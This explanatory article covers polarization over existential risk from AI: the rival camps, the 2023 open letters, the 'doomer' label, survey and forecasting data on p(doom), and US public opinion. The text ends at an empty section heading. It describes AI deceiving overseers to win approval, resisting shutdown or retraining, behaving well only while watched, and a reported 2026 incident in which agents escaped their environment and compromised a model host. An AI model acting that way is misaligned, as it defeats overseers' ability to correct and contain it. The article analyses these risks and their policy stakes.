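# Polarization over AI risk and the credibility of "doomer" warnings among policymakers

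## Who is called a doomer, and what it means for opinion to be polarized

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), along with company insiders and campaigners, warn that advanced AI could kill everyone or take the future permanently out of human hands. Such dangers are called existential risks, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, only a few bloggers, academics and autodidacts held this worry for decades, but by 2024 it had reached company boardrooms and the senior ranks of the US government. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX joined calls to slow AI development, according to Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The same month Scribner (2026), in *Trump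 and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, wrote that President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were rejecting "AI doomerism" more and more clearly.

"Doomer" is usually a hostile label for people who think existential risk from AI is serious. "The warners" is a more neutral name for them.

### The claim

Many AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. People who warn about AI risk start from the possibility that these companies will succeed and then build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

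Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback rather than writing out its behavior line by line, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. If they reward it whenever a human overseer approves of its work, it may learn to do good work or just to win approval, by deception if that is easier.

Finally, people may be unable to correct the mistake. Switching off or retraining a system would make almost any goal harder for it to reach, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist both, even if it had no hostility toward people. If it were more capable than its overseers, it might succeed.

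Each step can fail, and this is partly why people who know the argument equally well come out with very different figures. Someone who gives each of the three steps an even chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, ends up at 12.5 percent. Someone who gives each step 90 percent ends up at 73. People in the field call such a figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. (In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers cited by Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half put extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.)

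### The other camps

Accelerationists want AI developed faster and see regulation as the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023, is close to the center of this camp. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Andreessen often posts the tag "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. Accelerationists believe, roughly, that technology can solve all of humanity's problems, and so that delaying it also harms people.

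AI ethics critics focus first on present harms such as surveillance, bias and the often miserable conditions of the workers who prepare training data. Many doubt the extinction claims, and some, including Lennard, think talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from these harms.

Others expect AI to matter a great deal, but slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology and compare it to electricity (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Electricity took decades to remake the economy, as factories rewired and firms learned to use it. When a technology spreads at that pace, people have time to notice and repair its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor object to both utopian and dystopian forecasts because they treat AI as something like "a separate species".

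How these camps rank from most to least worried depends on the question. Most of the ethics critics disagree with the warners that AI could plausibly cause extinction, but the two groups are allies, or ought to be, on whether governments should regulate AI. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" under the heading "The Enemy". Arnold and Toner name several policies that would serve both groups' own goals, including independent audits, public tracking of AI incidents and clear legal liability for developers. In 2024, however, they saw the groups feuding and thought this was leaving the industry's lobbyists with less opposition.

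### The two letters of 2023

People warning about AI risk made their case to the public in two open letters. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

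The letter's reasons for a pause included propaganda, lost jobs, and the prospect of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it believed companies would like to pause but feared falling behind one another, and that a joint public commitment to a six-month pause would relieve the pressure. It also insisted that concern about AGI did not compete with concern about discrimination or labor.

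Institute staff had drafted the text in consultation with leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time the letter made the news on 29 March. Bengio also signed, as Mila, his own institute, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The count later reached 31,810. Pranksters or opponents added false names to the early list before the institute behind the letter tightened its checks. Some real signatories later hedged their support. The institute conceded that AGI was "a polarizing issue even for scientists".

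Later that year, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to bring up and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge requires people to know that others share their view. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could read the list of signatories and stop worrying about that.

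The statement mattered mainly because of who signed it. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of the three best-known labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the climate writer Bill McKibben, Bill Gates and Ted Lieu, a sitting member of Congress.

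The one-sentence statement's brevity probably helped it attract signatures. It leaves open how likely extinction is, when it might happen and what anyone should do about it, so the head of an AI lab could sign it and continue training larger models. Signing the pause letter, by contrast, meant endorsing a specific action with a deadline. Neither list of signatories measures how common the worry is among experts, since people chose whether to add their names. But after 2023 nobody could fairly say that only outsiders were worried.

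### From "stop" to "build it carefully"

People who agreed on one sentence still disagreed a good deal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize the warnings in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" for them to answer. They think the community does have a central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and wants AI development stopped. According to a 2025 profile quoted by Currier (2025), when Yudkowsky first met a New York Times reporter, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5 percent. In podcast host Liron Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, puts the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone at 75 percent, but the chance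 of disaster if someone built it tomorrow with current methods at over 90 percent. He says most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people won't build it. So a p(doom) is partly a forecast about politics, and two people with the same view of the technology can give different numbers because one trusts governments more.

A less absolute call to stop has drawn far more signatures than the pause letter did. The Future of Life Institute followed that letter in 2025 with a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The 2025 call has 134,015 signatures.

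Amodei has been at the other end of this range. In a July 2025 interview that Lichtenberg reports, he dismissed the claim that nobody can build AI safely as "nonsense" and called such positions "intellectually and morally unserious". He wanted regulation and a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems, but he bristled at the idea that he wanted to slow things down. Fourteen months later he was one of the executives urging a slowdown, so the position of someone who warns about AI can change.

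They also differ about timing. For an MIT Technology Review article whose opening appears in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a post in the newsletter Obsolete, the newsletter's author interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. They did not think this affected their core argument, which, in Russell's words, "isn't about imminence".

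### The label

The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. Popik, who collects word histories, cites a use from 1979 but finds the word rare until February 2005, when members of an internet message board began using it for people who thought dwindling oil would wreck the economy. People later used it for climate pessimists, and in 2018 users of the forum 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had stopped trying.

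Journalists now use "doomer" as shorthand for one side of the AI dispute, as in Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Opponents use it to dismiss warnings about AI. Obsolete records that after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's "AI czar", declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". A few of the people who give such warnings accept the label. Shapira, whose podcast is called *Doom Debates*, thinks it workable, while Stewart dislikes it but calls resistance "a hopeless battle". Amodei told an interviewer in 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer.

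The fullest case against the word is *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer who goes by Ruby. Ruby's main objection is that the word turns a belief into an identity. People can easily revise the view that things will probably go badly, but calling themselves doomers makes them members of a group, which people tend to defend. The word also sounds like "boomer", as in the put-down "OK boomer", and outsiders apply it more often than the people concerned choose it. Ruby had assumed that it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but found on asking around at a party that others understood it differently. The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes two of the meanings. In the broader sense, a doomer thinks extinction is plausible enough to be worth sacrifices to prevent, which includes many AI researchers and heads of labs. In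 the narrower sense, a doomer thinks extinction is highly probable, which includes Yudkowsky and few others.

In a third sense, a doomer is someone who believes doom is inevitable. Amodei dislikes the label, but he used "doomerism" this way in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Stewart rejects this meaning as a strawman, saying that if he believed doom was inevitable, he "would just be relaxing".

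This matters for how officials hear the warnings. Someone in government who learns that "the doomers" were wrong cannot tell which claim has failed. Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had in effect disproved the notion of "imminent AGI". That is a claim about dates, and a disappointing product in 2025 could at most count against an early date, not against the rest of the argument. (The name-calling runs both ways. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, borrows the vocabulary of climate politics for the other side.)

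### What "polarized" can mean

People mean several things when they call the AI debate polarized. In issue polarization, opinions on a question move toward opposite ends, regardless of party. In partisan sorting, opinions come to line up with party membership. Both can happen without changing the average response in a survey.

Suppose everyone in a country with two parties of equal size rates their concern about existential risk from AI from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

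| Public | Party A | Party B | Average | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the middle | all say 5 | all say 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Split inside both parties | half say 0, half say 10 | half say 0, half say 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Split between the parties | all say 10 | all say 0 | 5 | 10 |

All three publics have the same average opinion. The change from the first to the second is pure issue polarization. The change from the second to the third is pure sorting. The country has as many zeros and tens as before, but half the members of each party have changed either their minds or their party.

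The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 in the first public and 25 in the other two. In the second public all of that variance is within the parties, and in the third all of it is between them. Real publics fall somewhere in between. If 70 percent of Party A say 10 and 70 percent of Party B say 0, with everyone else at the opposite end, the party averages are 7 and 3. That four-point gap accounts for 4 of the 25 units of variance, or 16 percent, though it looks large on a chart. The remaining 84 percent is disagreement among people of the same party.

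In the second public, a legislator from either party who endorses the warnings pleases half of their own voters and annoys the other half, and can find partners in the other party. In the third, a Party B legislator who endorses them has no support among their own voters.

Camps can also dislike each other when their positions are not far apart. The feuding groups Arnold and Toner describe wanted many of the same laws. Shapira and Stewart agree with Amodei that AI is very dangerous, but still accuse him of "character assassination" for describing some of the people who warn about it as quasi-religious.

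Opinion also varies in salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Shapira says that when he tells people with no technical background that AI might go rogue and kill everybody, about three in four nod along, but they may not "lose sleep over it". This is one campaigner's impression, not a survey result. Voters like that would give a high number on the scale and then choose a candidate for other reasons, so an official could disregard their answer with little political risk.

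## Why experts disagree about the danger

Experts' estimates of p(doom) cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0 percent from the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, about 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, and almost 100 percent from Yudkowsky.

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects estimates from three researchers. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. One person could hold all three views without contradiction if they thought regulation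 or a slowdown fairly likely. People also disagree when they answer the same question, and simple arithmetic explains a good part of that disagreement.

### How disagreements multiply

Suppose a catastrophe requires that AGI comes soon, has harmful goals, and escapes correction. Two forecasters who multiply their probabilities for these steps might get the following results.

| Step | Worried forecaster | Skeptical forecaster | Ratio |
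| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI comes soon | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| It has harmful goals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| It escapes correction | 0.5 | 0.04 | 12.5 |
| All three | 0.2 (20%) | 0.0012 (0.12%) | 167 |

The forecasters' estimates differ by at most a factor of 13 on any step, but their totals differ by a factor of 167 because the ratios multiply. Settling one disagreement therefore does little to close the gap. If the skeptic accepted the other forecaster's 0.8 for the first step, the skeptic's total would rise only from 0.12 to 0.32 percent.

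Estimates also depend on how someone sets up the chain of steps. People seldom give any step toward catastrophe a 98 percent chance, so a longer list of steps tends to produce a lower probability of catastrophe. Many of those who warn about AI instead treat survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. If survival requires three safeguards and each has an 80 percent chance of working, humanity has a 51 percent chance of surviving. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses a chain of four steps and calls putting numbers on them "a daunting task".

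### What researchers answer when someone asks

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, according to its *FAQ*, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The group paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers and showed each of them one of three versions of a question about extinction. One asked for the chance that "future AI advances" cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another added a limit of 100 years. The third asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5 percent for the first two and 10 percent for the third, although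 losing control is just one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Respondents were assigned to the versions at random, so researchers as a group gave the narrower event a higher chance, which they wouldn't have done if they had firm probabilities in mind.

Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that among the 1,321 who answered the first version, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

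Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking the question this way promotes the idea of an apocalypse. Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers the second complaint fairly well by pointing out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. But if people who have barely considered the matter give the same median as everyone else, the 5 percent figure can't depend much on expertise.

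In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, more than half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, compared with 38 to 51 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, depending on the question's wording. AI Impacts does not seem to have published any results from its 2024 round under its own name. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger group of more than 4,000 researchers and think a few powerful voices have pushed the public debate toward extreme promises and threats. AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of the people contacted for that survey responded, compared with 15 percent for its own in 2023.

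### Two pictures of AI

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about one in ten worked on AI safety.

The respondents rated nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Other respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

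This helps explain why the differences in the table all run in the same direction. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will give low figures both for harmful goals and for escaping correction. If people judged each step separately, a high figure for one step would often offset a low figure for another, and their totals would be closer together.

Field also found that the skeptics knew less of the safety literature. Only 21 percent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown. Among respondents who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

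Field infers that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which may be right, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey. They also knew slightly less than the other respondents about ordinary machine learning, so each camp can point to gaps in the other's knowledge.

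### Does more argument help?

Field had respondents read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral news article, and found no significant change in their opinions. This suggests that skeptics are not merely unfamiliar with the arguments for AI risk.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case for extinction risk and answered objections. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The study is weak evidence about the general public because Soares co-wrote it and the audience had chosen to attend and was already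 unusually worried, with a median estimate of around 50 percent beforehand. Still, the difference between newcomers and self-described experts is what one would expect if people settle into a view early.

The most thorough test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. In 2022 it had held a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The experts put the risk from AI roughly ten times higher than the superforecasters did. (The experts may not have been typical of their fields: 42 percent had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which worries a good deal about AI, against 9 percent of the superforecasters.)

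The institute then brought 22 people together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023 to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and searched for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

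According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Yet each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding or a lack of reading can't explain much of the remaining gap.

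The totals in the table above are the real participants' final medians, but those participants agreed about the first step. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. If that step happens, the combined probability of the remaining steps is about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the skeptics. With two steps remaining, those figures would result if the concerned group gave each step a 48 percent chance and the skeptics gave each under 4 percent.

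The two sides were much closer about the long run. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median date was 2450.

### Whose forecasts have come true

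One way to choose between the camps is to compare their predictions so far. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

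This counts somewhat in favor of the people who worry more. But the experts were also more over-optimistic about climate technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate participants held no distinctive view about extinction, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030.

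| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it at least equals the best humans in both mental and physical work. The median expert's extinction risk figures for 2100 differ by only a factor of five between the two. So if two people accept those figures and disagree only about the speed of progress, their overall estimates can't differ by more than that. These percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because extinction is a stricter test than the death of a tenth of humanity, but they suggest that disagreement about timing alone can't produce gaps of a hundredfold or more.

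In the written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some optimists expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest account of why even very capable AI might not be so dangerous. They expect AI to spread slowly because laboratories can invent better methods quickly, but turning those methods into products that organizations adopt takes longer. A hospital that wants to let an AI choose treatments still has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable, and find out how it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail invention by decades where mistakes can kill.

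Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, or ability to change the world. In their view, an AI becomes powerful only when given money, permissions and control of machinery, which people can withhold. Their essay proposes controls mostly familiar from engineering and computer security, including limited access rights, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs for misbehaving systems. None of these requires the AI to have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to consist increasingly of supervising AI in these ways.

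A standard warning is that an AI could pursue a badly specified goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give such a system control of anything important. They argue that it would first have to prove itself in smaller jobs, and that an AI that interpreted its instructions so foolishly would fail at them.

In the table's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor give the third step a very low figure and think the first matters less than most people suppose. The obvious worry is that a system will behave well while it is weak or being watched, and differently once it has power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and reduce. Their optimism also depends on organizations being careful with permissions, but firms in a race may hand over control too soon.

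### Can p(doom) guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued separately in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use at all. They consider three ways of estimating it. Insurers count similar past events, but humanity has never gone extinct, and the extinction of other species is a poor guide to a risk from software. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and the record of craters, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which deserves trust when the person has a good record on similar questions.

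Forecasters have hardly any track record on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and another gives each 0.1 percent. If none of the disasters happens, the second looks better. But even if the first were exactly right, there would be a 37 percent chance of no disaster. A result of no disasters in 100 questions therefore does little to show which forecaster to believe, and nobody has 100 resolved questions about anything like extinction.

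Other writers agree that the numbers are weak. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts cannot have a track record on AGI, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In the 2022 tournament, the general public's median estimate fell from 5 percent to about 1 in 15 million when the question was put in a different form.

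Repetition can also make published figures look firmer. In November 2026, Kauk put the general version of AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations, so they were probably repeating what people had already published. An official who consulted several chatbots would find a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers.

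Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that a skeptical citizen need not accept someone else's hunch about extinction as such a reason. They favor policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates, chiefly ones that help society withstand shocks.

AI Impacts gives the usual reply that governments can't avoid guessing. Letting a technology develop freely is a bet that it is safe, even if nobody states the odds. A minister who disregards every estimate of the risk because all are unreliable has in practice chosen the policy that suits an estimate near zero.

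The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. But the 0.1 is as much a guess as any estimate of the risk itself. A well-meant policy may even increase the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think that confining advanced AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

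The unreliability of p(doom) is a much better argument against drastic measures than against modest ones. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone, in a world of 8.2 billion people. At a risk of 20 percent, it saves about 164 million lives in expectation. At the skeptics' 0.12 percent, it saves about one million, which would still justify a good deal of auditing and incident reporting. Many of the skeptics in the institute's study regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. A worldwide halt to AI development might have enormous downsides, so whether it is justified could well depend on whether the risk is 0.12 or 20 percent.

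### Facts, burden of proof and values

Disputes over p(doom) often mix factual disagreements about what will happen with other kinds that need different treatment. The institute found that its two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Evidence can in principle settle all of these factual questions, though some of it might arrive too late to be useful.

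The groups also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Because the world usually changes slowly, the skeptics wanted strong evidence before expecting a break with the past, and they put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought the burden fell on those who claim AI is safe, because the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents.

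One reader commenting on the study suggested that people who predict a departure from history have to make a long argument, so the concerned group may favor theory more because of its position than its temperament. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

Policy debates also divide over who bears the burden of proof. Signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted developers to show that their systems were safe, as makers of new drugs must, while accelerationists want critics to demonstrate harm first. Two people who both put p(doom) at 5 percent can take opposite sides, which is one reason support for a slowdown is a poor measure of anyone's p(doom). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing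 or stopping frontier development. Some of them may consider extinction unlikely and still want proof of safety.

Experts who agreed on the facts and on who must prove what would still differ in their values. Delaying a technology that cures diseases harms people who are ill now, whereas extinction would also prevent all future human lives, and people weigh these losses differently. The institute's two groups differed by a factor of 167 in their estimates for this century but by much less for the next thousand years, so how far apart they are depends partly on how much the distant future counts. People may also disagree about whether a future in which AIs replace humans is a catastrophe. Among Field's respondents, 57 percent thought that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about.

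### What the progress of 2026 has and hasn't settled

In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". That view has become much harder to defend. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30 percent. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

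Before that, in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had again asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, repeating a question from the previous summer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that expectations rose in both groups, by about twice as much among superforecasters as among experts, though 74 percent of participants moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. The median expert still put the midpoint of their forecast for AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, namely AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

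All this mainly affects the first step of the chain. If the skeptic in the table became certain that AGI was coming soon but changed no other estimate, the total would be 0.4 percent.

Evidence about the later steps is harder to interpret. The skeptics in the institute's study said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that agents might one day earn money, buy their own computing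 power and spread across networks beyond human control.

The incident shows that an AI system can escape the environment its developers meant to keep it in. It doesn't show that the system could survive an attempt to shut it down, which is the crux of the disagreement. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can call the escape a security failure, while someone who thinks of it as an agent will find it ominous. Both can also cite the pause, either as proof that people respond to warnings or as a sign of how close a leading company came to losing control.

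Even a clear answer to one of these questions might not bring the camps much closer. The institute calculated that one of its best cruxes would close, on average, only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030.

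## How divided the public is

Experts fall into fairly stable camps over the dangers of AI, while the American public is mostly wary of it. Until recently, Republicans and Democrats were about equally wary, but during 2026 a gap opened between them on some questions.

### Wariness in both parties

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, half of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). The parties used to be further apart. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, the share who were mostly concerned was about 15 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in both 2021 and 2023.

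Other polls asked different questions and found much the same. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, in which 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, 26 percent viewed AI favorably and 46 percent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Of all the people and institutions on NBC's list, only Iran was less popular. Twenty percent of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19 percent chose Democrats, and a third thought both parties inadequate.

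The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the summer survey, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative. The overall share had barely changed since the spring, but the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, so many people had shifted at least a little.

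Most people in both parties also want more regulation. In the summer, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, and 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported it, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* The question mentioned no drawbacks, which usually raises support for a policy. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

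### Where the parties have moved apart

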